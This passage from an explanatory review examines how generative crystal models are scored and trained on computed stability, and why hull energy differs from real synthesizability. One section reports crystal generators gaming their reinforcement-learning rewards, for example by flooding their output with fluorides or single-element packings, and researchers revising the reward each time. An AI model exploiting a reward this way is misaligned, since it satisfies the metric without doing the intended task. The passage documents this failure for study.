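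They also found that the number of crystals counted as unique can depend on the order in which they are generated. The standard matching software compares each crystal with those generated before it and allows small differences. Suppose crystal 2 matches both crystal 1 and crystal 3, but 1 and 3 are too far apart to match. The software counts one unique crystal in the order 1, 2, 3 but two in the order 1, 3, 2. When the team shuffled the same 10,000 crystals five times, the uniqueness rate moved only between 99.40 and 99.47 per cent, so the order has little effect on the scores. They found a more serious weakness, which is that the software compares structures only if the formulas agree. Since most generated formulas differ, it acts mainly as a check on composition.

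Their replacement grades all three properties. For a crystal with energy E above the hull, the stability score is

cS = 1 − E/τ for E between 0 and τ

with a value of 1 on or below the hull and 0 above τ. They set τ at 429 meV/atom, high enough to cover 99.9 per cent of a test set of known crystals. A crystal at 110 meV/atom then scores 0.74 and one at 90 meV/atom scores 0.79, where the old test gave 0 and 1. Uniqueness becomes the average distance from a crystal to the other samples, and novelty the distance to the nearest training crystal. The continuous score, cSUN, is the product of the three, each raised to a power that the user can choose.

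The team applied both scores to seven generators trained on MP-20, with 10,000 samples from each. The binary stability test rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the crystals from most models, and 96.5 per cent from CDVAE, an early diffusion model. CDVAE still had the highest continuous novelty score, apparently because it generated many physically implausible crystals unlike those in the training data.

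A held-out set of known crystals scored higher than every generator on binary SUN, but MatterGen and Chemeleon2 scored higher than the known crystals on cSUN. This is apparently because many of their unusual crystals lie between 100 and 429 meV/atom above the hull, where cSUN gives partial credit and binary SUN gives none. Whether the higher scores are an improvement depends on how many of these crystals anyone could make, which cSUN does not measure. Negishi and colleagues warn that the loose limit may let in more inaccessible crystals, and that the score is not a probability of synthesis. cSUN grades distance to the hull more finely than binary SUN, but it uses the same hull and learned potential.

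### Training models on the score

Training a generator to imitate known crystals does not teach it to favor stable new ones. Reinforcement learning can add that preference. The model generates crystals, a program gives each a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward crystals more likely. The reward can be any quantity that a program can compute quickly, which is why learned potentials made rewarding stability practical.

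Some methods reward generative models for low formation energy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two of them, MatInvent and RLFEF, and recommends evaluations that go beyond formation energy. Such evaluations are needed because compounds with negative formation energies can still be unstable, as Bartel's count of these compounds shows.

Park and Walsh instead rewarded distance to the hull together with novelty and variety. The total for each crystal is

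r = r_creativity + r_stability + 0.1 r_structure + r_composition

Creativity is 1 for a crystal that is both unique and novel, 0 for one that is neither, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. The last two terms measure how much a crystal adds to the variety of structures and formulas in its batch. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates a group of crystals from the same starting condition and compares each crystal's reward with the group's average. It then makes the choices that produced crystals with above-average rewards more likely.

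Training raised the mSUN rate of Chemeleon2 from 15.9 to 61.3 per cent on 10,000 samples, compared with 41.0 per cent for MatterGen. On the smaller MP-20 data, the rate rose from 7.6 to 26.0 per cent. Uniqueness fell from 99.4 to 88.7 per cent, which Park and Walsh attribute to mild mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing the same few outputs. When they removed the variety terms, the collapse became severe. The model generated almost only one formula, with small changes to the cell and the atomic positions, and each variant still counted as unique and novel.

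The share of transition metals in the generated crystals rose from 26.2 to 35.6 per cent, and that of non-metals fell from 27.2 to 16.3 per cent. The largest cluster consisted mainly of metallic compounds of several elements, such as Mg2AgCdPb. Park and Walsh interpret the pattern as systematic exploration, in which the model starts from a favourable known structure and mixes in more elements. They acknowledge that different elements might share the same sites at random in such complex compositions.

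Negishi and colleagues removed the separate variety terms and used the score itself as the reward, again with Chemeleon2. Training on binary SUN raised that score to 42.7 per cent, compared with 26.5 per cent for the original reward, but 611 of the 10,000 crystals had the formula Gd5Ir2. Training on cSUN gave even less variety. The model produced only 287 different formulas, and three of them, CsHg5, AcScHg2 and Cs6RbHg, accounted for almost a quarter of the output. It had a high cSUN score but scored only 4.8 per cent on binary SUN.

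The team's likely explanation is that the program checked uniqueness only within batches of 160 crystals, so the model was not penalized for repeating crystals from one batch to the next. Giving uniqueness ten times the weight raised the number of formulas to 1,980 and restored most of the binary score, but the original reward, which included variety terms, produced 6,807 formulas.

### How generators exploited the reward

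*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed published record of what goes wrong when generators are rewarded for stability. The researchers trained a generator called OMatG with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, which they applied directly to the choice of elements. Earlier work on such generators had frozen that choice or handled it indirectly. Each version of their reward led to crystals that scored well without being better materials, so they revised it each time.

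| Reward | What the generator produced | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Little movement during relaxation | Nearly motionless crystals with implausible energies | Reward energy instead |
| Low formation energy | Fluorides far above the hull; the share of crystals with fluorine rose from 14 to 91 per cent | Reward energy above the hull |
| Low energy above the hull, without a floor | Lithium–oxygen compositions that the potential placed far below the hull | No extra credit below the hull |
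| The same with a floor, plus a term for geometry | Two-element oxides and fluorides with few known competitors | No credit if the hull has fewer than 12 nearby reference phases |
| The nearly final reward | Single elements in new packings | A penalty for every single-element crystal |

In the fluoride run, the median formation energy fell to −2.31 eV/atom, which indicates very strong bonding, but the median crystal was 1,080 meV/atom above the hull. Formation energy, the reward, had become almost completely unrelated to the stability it was meant to improve.

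The single-element exploit resulted from the previous fix. Prakash and colleagues had chosen neither to reward nor to penalise crystals with too few reference phases, and the generator shifted towards producing them. It made common metals such as magnesium in slightly unusual packings, which lie close to the hull and match no entry in the database. These made up 53.5 per cent of the crystals that passed the mSUN test. The team ran 20 of them through MatterGen's evaluation software, which accepted 16 as stable, unique and novel. Reinforcement learning can introduce the fault in a generator that didn't show it before. A version trained on the Alexandria database had no such crystals among its successes before reinforcement learning and 104 per 1,000 samples afterwards.

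The final reward is

r = −1 + c (r_stability + r_creativity + 1) + 0.4 r_variety

where r_stability is minus the energy above the hull in eV/atom, held between −1 and 0, and c falls from 1 towards 0 as a formula recurs within its group. A new and unique crystal 50 meV/atom above the hull earns −1 + (−0.05 + 1 + 1) = 0.95, before the variety term. If repetition halves c, it earns about −0.03.

With this reward, the mSUN rate on LeMat-GenBench rose from 13.4 to 45.5 per cent of 2,500 samples. Two controls suggest that training did more than select good crystals from the untrained model's output. Picking the best 2,500 of 47,795 crystals from the untrained model gave only 7.7 per cent, because most of the stable ones were already known. Training with the choice of elements frozen and only the stability term as the reward gave 9.8 per cent. The reward and the benchmark overlap, since both count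 novelty and uniqueness, but training without the creativity term still gave 39.3 per cent.

Before training, 8 of the 2,500 crystals passed the strict SUN test, and after training 7 did. All the gain was in crystals that needed the 100 meV/atom allowance. The average energies suggest that these crystals came from compositions where the hull is shallow. The trained model's valid crystals had a mean formation energy of −55 meV/atom and lay on average 70 meV/atom above the hull. If both averages use the same elemental references, the hull at those compositions was only about 125 meV/atom deep, compared with about 925 for the untrained model. With a hull that shallow, even the unreacted elements would be only about 25 meV/atom outside the allowance. The reward does not always lead to this outcome, since the same reward inside the Chemeleon2 system gave 52 strict successes and a mean formation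 energy of −837 meV/atom.

Prakash and colleagues checked the learned potential by running DFT on a sample of crystals from several of their runs. Where the hull had enough reference phases, DFT and the potential gave the same result on metastability for 63 of 67 crystals, with an average difference of 16 meV/atom. The exceptions include Mg2Yb4, which the potential placed 12 meV/atom below the hull and DFT placed 155 meV/atom above it. This is good evidence that the final gains do not come mainly from errors in the potential. Where the hull had few reference phases, DFT again reproduced most of the energies, but it could not settle whether the crystals were stable, because the DFT hull lacked the same competing phases. Such crystals make up 23.5 per cent of the final model's successes. Prakash and colleagues count them as candidates and ask that benchmarks report how many reference phases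 were used for each claim.

### Hull energy presented as synthesizability

Park and Walsh describe 100 meV/atom as a common practical criterion for compounds that chemists could make. Others drop this qualification. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Split-Head Quantum Generative Adversarial Network for Crystalline Material Discovery*, trained a generator against a second network that tries to tell its crystals from real ones. Part of the generator is a small quantum circuit, which they simulated on an ordinary computer. They trained it on about 100 compounds of magnesium, manganese and oxygen, a system of interest for batteries.

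To evaluate "real-world laboratory synthesizability", the team relaxed the generated crystals with a learned potential, CHGNet, and computed each crystal's energy above the hull. They treated crystals less than 80 meV/atom above the hull as highly viable candidates for synthesis. Their best results were four versions of Mg2MnO4 at about 53 meV/atom. A second potential, MACE, gave about 51 meV/atom, which the team took as strong confirmation that the phases are stable.

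They report no attempt to make the compound, and the test does not cover starting materials, temperature or competing reactions. Both potentials imitate DFT, so their agreement can at best show what DFT would have predicted, which in this case is that the compound should decompose. The four versions may also be the same crystal, because MACE gives them energies within 0.01 meV/atom of one another, as one would expect if they had all relaxed to one structure.

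## Where computed stability departs from real stability

A prediction that a crystal is stable depends on three estimates. A neural network estimates the energy that DFT would give, DFT estimates the true energy at absolute zero, and researchers use that energy to estimate what will form in a furnace, often at 1,000 K or more. A better network reduces only the error in the first estimate, and most criticism of GNoME's crystals concerns the other two.

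### Learned models against DFT

GNoME's final networks reproduced DFT energies with a mean absolute error of 11 meV/atom, which is small compared with most formation energies. But a crystal counts as stable only if it lies on or below the hull, so a small error can change the classification of a crystal near it. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, a crystal that DFT places 30 meV/atom above the hull has a less than 2 per cent chance of being wrongly predicted to lie on or below it. For a crystal 5 meV/atom above the hull, the chance is 36 per cent.

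*Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such mistakes happen. The benchmark allows models to train on the Materials Project as it stood in October 2022 and tests them on 215,488 crystals that another group generated by substituting elements and relaxed with DFT. As in a real search, the models receive only the unrelaxed crystals. About 15 per cent of the test crystals (32,942) lie on or below the Materials Project's hull.

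The best of the 13 models in the December 2024 version, EquiformerV2 + DeNS, had an average error of 36 meV/atom. It found 86 per cent of the stable crystals, or about 28,500. It also labelled about 8,500 unstable crystals as stable, so 23 per cent of its picks were wrong. For versions of CHGNet and MACE, the potentials that Chang and colleagues used to judge Mg2MnO4, the figures were 49 and 42 per cent. Unstable crystals outnumber stable ones by more than five to one in the test set, so mislabelling even a small share of them produces many false positives.

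A lower average error does not always make a model better at this task. The model CGCNN had an average error of 138 meV/atom, and 44 per cent of its picks were right. A variant trained on slightly distorted crystals cut the error to 113 meV/atom, but only 39 per cent of its picks were right. Its predictions clustered more tightly around the hull, where a small error can change the label. Riebesell and colleagues call the region where a model's average error exceeds a crystal's distance from the hull the "triangle of peril". All the models made larger errors on crystals above the hull than on those below it. The team suspects this is because stable materials are over-represented in the Materials Project.

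The models do much better if a researcher tests only their top-ranked crystals. About 97 per cent of the 10,000 crystals that EquiformerV2 + DeNS ranked as most stable were stable according to DFT. Learned models are therefore good at finding crystals well below the hull but poor at sorting those close to it.

Merchant and colleagues used DFT to check the crystals the networks selected, so these errors did not add false entries to GNoME's list. The errors did waste computing time on unstable crystals, and they presumably led the networks to reject some stable ones. When developers score a generator with a learned potential alone, however, the potential's errors remain in the published rate.

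### DFT against the true energy

Riebesell and colleagues note that learned models are less useful for discovery than their small errors in formation energy suggest, because their errors are random while those of DFT are systematic. If DFT underestimates the energy of every compound in a family by 50 meV/atom, the error cancels when two of them are compared, whereas random errors do not cancel this way. DFT's errors also cancel poorly when a compound competes with something bonded very differently, such as a gas.

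This may explain TbSmF30, a strange entry on GNoME's list. Terbium and samarium usually lose three electrons each, so together they would bind six fluorine atoms, but the predicted crystal has 30 for each such pair. Cheetham and Seshadri found that it contains many F2 molecules, some isolated and others linking the clusters around the metal atoms. They know of no fluoride with either feature and think such a crystal is highly unlikely to exist at ordinary pressure. They also saw other entries with a large excess of negative ions, and suggest that these may result from the difficulty of handling the energy of a gas in these calculations.

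TbSmF30 competes with a mixture of ordinary fluorides, such as TbF3 and SmF3, and about twelve molecules of fluorine gas. Those molecules contain three quarters of all the atoms. If the calculation overestimated the energy of the gas by 20 meV per fluorine atom, compared with the same molecules packed in a crystal, TbSmF30 would look 15 meV/atom more stable than it is. The calculation also leaves out the entropy the molecules would gain by escaping as a gas, which further favours decomposition at ordinary temperatures.

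Merchant and colleagues had used PBE, a standard functional fast enough for large searches. To test how much their results depended on that choice, they recomputed some of the crystals with r²SCAN, which is generally more accurate but takes about five times as long. Of the recomputed crystals, 84 per cent of those with two or three elements remained stable, as did 86.8 per cent of those with four. The comparable figure for crystals in the Materials Project was 90 per cent.

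The 90 per cent figure suggests that much of the loss comes from differences between the functionals and would affect any list of this kind. GNoME's crystals did somewhat worse, as expected, because a search that selects for low PBE energy also selects crystals whose energy PBE underestimates. If 13 to 16 per cent of the whole list failed in the same way, about 50,000 to 60,000 of the 381,000 crystals would drop off the hull. The main paper gives no rate for crystals with five or six elements, where the hull is least complete.

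This check compares one approximation with another, not with experiment. Both sets of calculations also assume absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal, so comparing them cannot expose errors that come from those assumptions.

Public databases also disagree about which compounds are stable. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 three-element compounds that at least one of the Materials Project, the OQMD and Alexandria listed as stable or nearly so. For 15 of the 34, one database put the formula below the convex hull of competing phases and another put it above.

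| Compound | OQMD (meV/atom) | Materials Project (meV/atom) | Alexandria (meV/atom) | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZrPt5Si | −41.8 | −41.8 | −21.5 | The predicted structure |
| ScCrC2 | −10.0 | 26.1 | 26.8 | The predicted structure, already known |
| YCoSi | −42.9 | 16.9 | −31.1 | A known polymorph 32 meV/atom above the predicted one |
| Hf2MoIr | −12.0 | −9.1 | 3.7 | A partly disordered version of the predicted structure |
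| Ti2Pt8Ge | −3.9 | −45.4 | 103.0 | Not the predicted structure |

The numbers are decomposition energies, which are negative for compounds that a database lists as stable. The databases include different structures and competing phases, so the differences between their values do not come from DFT error alone. For GdPt2Ge, for example, the OQMD and Alexandria gave different lowest-energy structures, and the sample had the Alexandria structure. Still, a researcher who takes a candidate from one database could find that another lists it as unstable. ScCrC2 formed almost pure although two of the three databases put it 26 meV/atom above the hull.

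### From absolute zero to the furnace

The entropy term in the free energy, −TS, vanishes at absolute zero but grows with temperature, so a hot furnace favours phases with higher entropy. The entropy from atomic vibrations can differ between two polymorphs. This may be why YCoSi and YCoSi3 formed polymorphs 32 and 8 meV/atom, respectively, above the predicted ones. Errors in DFT or rapid cooling from the melt could also explain either result.

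The other part is configurational entropy. For a completely random mixture, Peng and Zhong (2026), in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, give it as

ΔS = −N k Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ

where N is the number of positions that the elements share, xᵢ is the fraction of them that element i occupies, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 meV per kelvin.

GNoME's predicted crystal of TbSmSeO2, for example, has terbium on one site and samarium on another. Cheetham and Seshadri consider it virtually certain that the two would mix, because both ions have a charge of +3 and their radii are similar, at 0.92 and 0.96 ångströms. If each element fills half of the shared positions at random, the mixing entropy is k ln 2 per position, which lowers the free energy at 1,000 K by about 60 meV per position. Two of every five atoms are on these positions, so the reduction is about 24 meV/atom. The ordered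 crystal is stable against mixing at 1,000 K only if its energy is lower than that of the random mixture by more than this amount.

The same formula gives the gain for other predicted compounds, assuming that the similar metals mix completely:

| Predicted compound | Metals that would mix | Share of atoms mixed | Gain at 300 K (meV/atom) | Gain at 1,000 K (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyHo2Rh9 | Dy, Ho | 3 of 12 | 4 | 14 |
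| TaCr2O6 | Ta, Cr | 3 of 9 | 5 | 18 |
| TbSmSeO2 | Tb, Sm | 2 of 5 | 7 | 24 |
| TbHo2Tm9Co4 | Tb, Ho, Tm | 12 of 16 | 14 | 47 |

The energy gains from entropy at 1,000 K are about as large as the margins that decide whether a crystal counts as stable. GNoME counted a crystal as stable however small its margin. Without an entropy term, DFT ranks the lowest-energy ordered arrangement as the most stable, even if only a thousandth of an electronvolt separates it from the alternatives.

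The table gives upper limits, because the formula assumes that every arrangement has the same energy. Peng and Zhong describe a simple correction, the regular solution model, which adds an energy of mixing:

ΔH = N Ω x_A x_B

If Ω is negative, unlike neighbours attract and the elements tend to mix. If it is positive, they tend to separate. With Ω at +100 meV and equal amounts of both elements, for example, mixing raises the energy by 25 meV per shared position, and entropy outweighs that increase above about 420 K. When unlike neighbours attract strongly, the atoms can form a regular alternating pattern, which entropy breaks up only at a high temperature. Two metals with different charges or sizes may therefore stay ordered in a furnace, while two rare earths adjacent in the periodic table probably will not.

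Entropy also affects which compositions are stable. A mixture like TbSmSeO2 could lie 15 meV/atom above the hull at absolute zero and still be stable at 1,000 K. The hull therefore leaves out some real solid solutions, and it also includes ordered crystals that would not form. When GNoME predicts an ordered crystal, the composition may well be right even if the arrangement of atoms is wrong, because mixing lowers the free energy further.

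Cooling the sample does not necessarily restore the order. At room temperature the gain from disorder for TbSmSeO2 is only about 7 meV/atom, so a modest energy advantage for the ordered structure would outweigh it. But atoms in a solid move very slowly at that temperature, and Peng and Zhong note that a material can keep the disorder it had when it formed. They also warn against treating order and disorder as the only possibilities, since a sample can be partly ordered, or look random on average while atoms of some elements still tend to sit next to certain others.

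### Too little symmetry

Separating two elements that would normally mix also lowers a crystal's symmetry, as with sodium and potassium in the structure of table salt. The known compound La2SeO2 is centrosymmetric, meaning that reversing every position through a central point leaves the crystal unchanged. This inversion swaps the two lanthanum atoms. In the predicted TbSmSeO2, it would swap terbium and samarium, so the crystal is not centrosymmetric.

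Cheetham and Seshadri looked for this effect across all 384,870 entries in GNoME's published list. The four most common space groups in the list all lack inversion symmetry. Cheetham and Seshadri estimate that these four account for about 34 per cent of the entries, although the counts they print add up to 35 per cent. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common space groups lacks inversion symmetry, and it accounts for about 1 per cent of structures.

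| Space group | Has inversion symmetry | Share of GNoME's list (per cent) | Share of the ICSD (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pm | No | 12.7 | Not given |
| P1 | No | 10.2 | Not given |
| Amm2 | No | 6.9 | Not given |
| Cm | No | 5.2 | Not given |
| Pnma | Yes | 1.6 | About 8 |
| P2₁/c | Yes | 0.7 | About 8 |

About a tenth of GNoME's entries belong to P1, the space group whose only symmetry is the repetition of the cell. Cheetham and Seshadri also found entries whose cells had almost the proportions of a more symmetric crystal, as expected if the ordering had only slightly distorted that crystal.

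Part of the difference could have other causes. The two collections contain different chemistry, and GNoME's has more compounds with many elements. Many real compounds also become less symmetric on cooling, so calculations at absolute zero should give lower symmetry than measurements at room temperature. Cheetham and Seshadri considered this explanation but found no evidence for it in the entries they examined. Artificial ordering is the most likely main cause, given their examples and GNoME's reliance on partial substitution, which creates ordered patterns by design. But the comparison of space groups cannot show how many entries are affected.

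### How many predictions would be disordered

Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, estimated that number with a neural network. They first examined 219,719 structures in the ICSD and found disorder in 47 per cent. In almost three quarters of these, two or more elements shared a site. Sharing was most common between similar elements, especially rare earths, and almost never happened between positive and negative ions. It was also more common in compounds with more elements, and most ordered entries had three elements while most disordered ones had four.

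They then trained a classifier to predict from a formula alone whether elements would share a site. The training data were structures measured at room temperature and normal pressure, 35 per cent of them disordered. The best version classified 90 per cent of the test structures correctly, compared with 65 per cent for a rule that always predicted order.

The classifier predicted disorder in 80 to 84 per cent of the about 554,000 crystals in GNoME's expanded list, and in 39 to 47 per cent of Materials Project compounds with no match in the ICSD. The lower figure in each range comes from a stricter cut-off, at which the classifier wrongly flagged just under 5 per cent of ordered ICSD compounds as disordered. If that error rate also held for GNoME's list, at least 79 per cent of the entries would really be disordered.

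Jakob and colleagues warn that the estimate is considerably uncertain because GNoME's formulas differ greatly from those in the training data. They also split the structures at random into training and test sets, and some formulas appear more than once, so the 90 per cent accuracy may be too high for unfamiliar compounds. On the other hand, the classifier ignores positional disorder, in which atoms of one element occupy only some of the available positions, so the true total could be higher. Small checks gave mixed results. The classifier predicted disorder in nine of ten GNoME compounds that Cheetham and Seshadri had picked at random and judged to be artificially ordered, but in only 16 of 23 compounds from the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, that chemists already knew in disordered form.

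Di Gianluca and colleagues provide direct laboratory evidence, though their targets came from other databases. Ten of their 34 samples formed a disordered or only partly ordered version of the predicted structure, or one whose full order they could not determine. An eleventh formed another solid solution. They identified disorder by checking for superlattice lines, weak extra lines in the diffraction pattern that appear only if the elements alternate regularly. When they annealed Hf2MoIr at 1,000 °C for a week, the hafnium partly separated onto its own site, but the line that would have shown ordered molybdenum and iridium was still missing. A long anneal at a lower temperature might order some of these compounds, so these results from ordinary synthesis do not prove that the ordered forms are unstable at every temperature.

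Only six samples formed the predicted structure. The classifier had given all six a probability of disorder of 0.20 or less, while some compounds had probabilities above one half. But many other samples with low probabilities separated into several phases instead.

Generative models have the same problem. MatterGen proposed TaCr2O6 as an ordered crystal, but when Zeni and colleagues made it, the tantalum and chromium shared a site at random. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, traces part of the problem to the training data. MatterGen learned from at least three structures of a closely related oxide, TaCrO4, that put tantalum and chromium on separate sites, although all the experimental evidence suggests that they mix. Database builders make these ordered approximations for DFT, and a generator trained on them learns to propose ordered structures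 for materials that are disordered in real samples.

### Correcting for disorder and its cost

The direct remedy is to calculate the free energy of the disordered phase and compare it with that of the ordered one. This requires the energies of many arrangements of the atoms. If two elements share 16 positions equally, there are 12,870 ways to place them, and with 32 positions there are about 600 million. Symmetry makes many of these equivalent, but far too many remain to calculate them all with DFT.

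Researchers therefore use shortcuts. Cluster expansion fits a simple formula to the DFT energies of a small sample of arrangements and uses it to estimate the rest. A second method builds a single cell in which the neighbours are distributed much as they would be in a random mixture. The simplest method replaces the mixed atoms with an imaginary average atom, which ignores any preference for particular neighbours. Learned potentials can make the first two methods much faster, and Peng and Zhong expect further reductions in computation. Even so, Peng and Zhong, like Jakob and colleagues, regard the full treatment as impractical for large searches today. Cheetham and Seshadri say that the tools exist but do not scale to the number of crystals GNoME considered.

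Defenders of the hull base their case largely on this computational burden. Riebesell and colleagues accept that vibrations and mixing change the stability of real materials, and that small cells can produce artificial order. They argue that energy above the hull is still the largest term and strongly predicts whether a material is stable or metastable, so it remains the best compromise for ranking many candidates. Jakob and colleagues add that an ordered structure can give a rough estimate of the properties of its disordered version. Cheetham and Seshadri, although critical of GNoME, also found its overall compositions credible. These arguments are a good defence of the hull as a first filter, but a weaker defence of presenting the filtered list as stable crystals with known structures.

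Some newer generators represent disorder directly. *Dis-GEN* (2025) describes a crystal by its symmetry-related sites, so it can put several elements, or empty positions, on one site. *EP-Flow* (2026) starts from a formula and predicts the fraction of each element on every site, along with the atomic positions and the unit cell. Neither method by itself establishes that the resulting phase is stable, which requires comparing its free energy with that of competing phases.

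Simple filters take far less computation. Cheetham and Seshadri suggest encoding the fact that the rare earths and yttrium behave alike, as do zirconium and hafnium, so that a program could recognise TbSmSeO2 as a probable mixture before running DFT. Jakob and colleagues propose using their classifier to decide which candidates need the more computationally demanding treatment. It needs only the formula, so it can process an entire database quickly.

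Di Gianluca and colleagues tried such a filter on a small scale. Eight of their 34 targets came from a list that the classifier had already screened for order. None of these formed a random solid solution, while 11 of the 26 unscreened targets did. Of the eight, three formed the predicted structure (one with some mixing of aluminium and copper), two formed a different polymorph, and three separated into other phases.

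## Stability and whether a compound can be made

Even an exact free energy at the furnace temperature would not be enough to predict whether a compound forms, because a reaction between solids can stop long before equilibrium. Chemists have made thousands of compounds that lie above the computed hull, and they have failed to make others that lie on it.

### Compounds above the hull

Developers often quote statistics from a 2016 study by Sun and colleagues. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found about half of the experimentally reported compounds in the ICSD on the hull, and 90 per cent of the other half no more than 67 meV/atom above it. About 95 per cent of known compounds therefore lie on the hull or within 67 meV/atom above it. Negishi and colleagues give such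 statistics as one of three justifications for the usual threshold of 100 meV/atom, along with the accuracy of DFT and the likely effect of entropy.

The share of compounds that are metastable depends on whether one counts compositions or structures. *Physical descriptor for the Gibbs energy of inorganic crystalline solids* (2018) gives about 34 per cent for compositions in the ICSD, compared with about 50 per cent for structures in earlier work. Polymorphs probably explain much of the difference, since only a count of structures includes all the higher-energy ones.

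In more recent counts, more compounds lie far above the hull. Ebrahimzadeh, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, examined 44,541 Materials Project entries that also appear in the ICSD and found that 7,132, or 16 per cent, were at least 100 meV/atom above the hull. Negishi and colleagues counted 20 per cent above that threshold and 4.9 per cent at 429 meV/atom or more.

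One likely reason for the increase is that researchers have added many competing phases since 2016, which can only lower the hull. Some of the high entries are probably artificial orderings of disordered crystals rather than truly metastable compounds, and others may be phases made under high pressure, which the standard hull ignores. A few of Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues' entries are more than 5,000 meV/atom above the hull. They interpret these as metastable phases, or phases that need special conditions, but an energy that large is comparable to the energy that holds many solids together, so an error in the entry or the calculation is more likely.

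Even so, a real compound can lie above the hull for good physical reasons. Some compounds are stable at the temperature where they form and then cool too quickly to decompose. LaNb3O9, for example, lies 31 meV/atom above the hull at absolute zero, but Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that it becomes more stable as the temperature rises, and chemists have reported making it at 1,273 K. Other compounds appear because they form faster than the stable phase. *Understanding crystallization pathways leading to manganese oxide polymorph formation* (2018) notes that well-crystallised metastable phases often appear before the equilibrium phase, both in solid-state reactions and in water. Small changes in conditions can affect how long these phases last or which ones the reaction passes through.

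Metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms, may all be metastable. In *Predicting the Thermodynamic Limits of Metal–Organic Framework Metastability*, Dallmann, Saha and Rosen (2026) used DFT to compute hulls for more than 20,000 of these frameworks and related compounds. Their results support this hypothesis and the idea that permanent pores always raise a crystal's energy. If so, a search that accepted only crystals on the hull would miss every such framework. Dallmann and colleagues still find the energy above the hull useful for judging whether chemists could make a newly proposed framework.

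### Why a stable compound may not form

The usual way to make an oxide is to mix powders that together contain the right elements and heat them, normally without melting them. The grains react where they touch, so the first products usually come from two powders at a time. These products, called intermediates, then react with each other or with the remaining powder. Each step releases energy, and if the early steps release most of the total, little is left to drive the last one.

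Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe a reaction that stalled in this way. They ran the A-Lab, the automated laboratory in Berkeley, and one of its targets was the phosphate CaFe2P2O9. In the first attempts, the powders formed iron phosphate and calcium phosphate. The remaining step, once the atoms on both sides are balanced, is

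Ca3(PO4)2 + 4 FePO4 + Fe2O3 → 3 CaFe2P2O9

According to the Materials Project's energies, this step releases only 8 meV/atom. The A-Lab's software then looked for starting powders that would avoid those two phosphates, and found a route through a different intermediate:

2 CaFe3P3O13 + CaO → 3 CaFe2P2O9

This step releases 77 meV/atom, and the yield of the target rose by about 70 per cent. Both routes had the same target, so its energy above the hull was the same.

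Nucleation theory, which describes how new crystals start to grow, explains why a small release of energy can stall a reaction. A new crystal has to create a surface, which costs energy, and a very small crystal has a lot of surface for its volume. It must therefore get over an energy barrier before growth pays off. For a spherical crystal the barrier is

ΔG* = 16πσ³ / 3(Δg)²

where σ is the energy per unit area of the new surface and Δg is the energy released per unit volume of crystal. If σ is the same on both routes, reducing the energy released from 77 to 8 meV/atom makes the barrier about 93 times higher. This is only a rough guide to reactions between powders, in which atoms also have to travel through solid grains. But it shows how a reaction can be favourable on paper and still barely proceed in four hours, the time the A-Lab held its samples at full temperature.

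Competing reactions are another obstacle. Schlesinger and colleagues use a measure called Γ, which scores a recipe as well as a compound:

Γ = w₀ΔG + w₁C₁ + w₂C₂

Here ΔG is the free energy of the reaction that forms the target, which is negative for a favourable reaction. C₁ measures how much more energy the starting powders would release by forming the best competing product. C₂ measures how readily the target, once formed, reacts with leftover powder. The weights w are for the user to choose, and a lower Γ means a more selective recipe. Two oxides at almost the same height above the hull can have very different scores:

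| | LaNb3O9 | LaGaO3 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy above the hull at 0 K (meV/atom) | 31 | 33 |
| C₁, competition from other products (meV/atom) | 115 | 57 |
| C₂, reaction with leftover powder (meV/atom) | 186 | 55 |
| Γ for the published recipe (meV/atom) | 102 | 40 |

Lanthanum oxide and niobium oxide release more energy by forming LaNbO4 than by forming LaNb3O9, and any LaNb3O9 that forms tends to react with leftover lanthanum oxide. Chemists have made both compounds, so a high Γ suggests that a compound may be hard to make but doesn't rule it out. Schlesinger and colleagues computed Γ for 2,495 published reactions that produced three-element oxides and found that 92 per cent scored below 100 meV/atom. In 41 per cent of the reactions, chemists had used the starting powders that the calculation ranks best.

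Some obstacles have little to do with either measure. The ammonium phosphates in the A-Lab's recipes for CaCr2P2O9 evaporated before they could react, which changed the composition of the sample. Another target, Mo(PO3)5, melted and solidified as a glass, because its atoms can settle into a disordered arrangement only 61 meV/atom higher in energy than the crystal.

### The hull as a first filter

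The hull is still useful, because most of the compounds that chemists have made lie on or very close to it. In Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues' data, half of the compounds that chemists had made were less than 0.4 meV/atom above the hull, while the median for all the other entries was 77 meV/atom. Keeping only entries within 100 meV/atom of the hull would discard about a third of the database, including 16 per cent of the compounds that chemists had made. About 43 per cent of the entries within that limit had been made, compared with 17 per cent of those beyond it.

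The comparison supports the hull's defenders, but it probably overstates the filter's accuracy, because many of the hypothetical entries may never have interested a chemist. Schlesinger and colleagues tested several learned alternatives and still recommend the hull for preliminary screening.

However, the statistics on known compounds measure what share of the compounds already made lie near the hull. Anyone choosing what to make next needs to know what share of the compounds near the hull can be made, which could be low even if the first share were 100 per cent. The filter also cannot rank the crystals that pass it. Every crystal on GNoME's original list had passed, so the energy above the hull does not help a chemist choose among them.

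### GNoME's 736 matches

Merchant and colleagues did offer some laboratory evidence. Other groups had independently made 736 crystals whose experimental structures in the ICSD match crystals GNoME had found from its 2021 starting databases.

Comparing GNoME's list with laboratory structures is a fair test in one respect, because the experimenters chose their compounds independently of the GNoME team. A procedure that produced mostly nonsense would be unlikely to match hundreds of these structures. But chemists also look for new compounds by replacing elements in known ones, so the matches probably come mainly from the parts of the list where a chemist would have looked anyway, and they are weaker evidence for the unusual entries.

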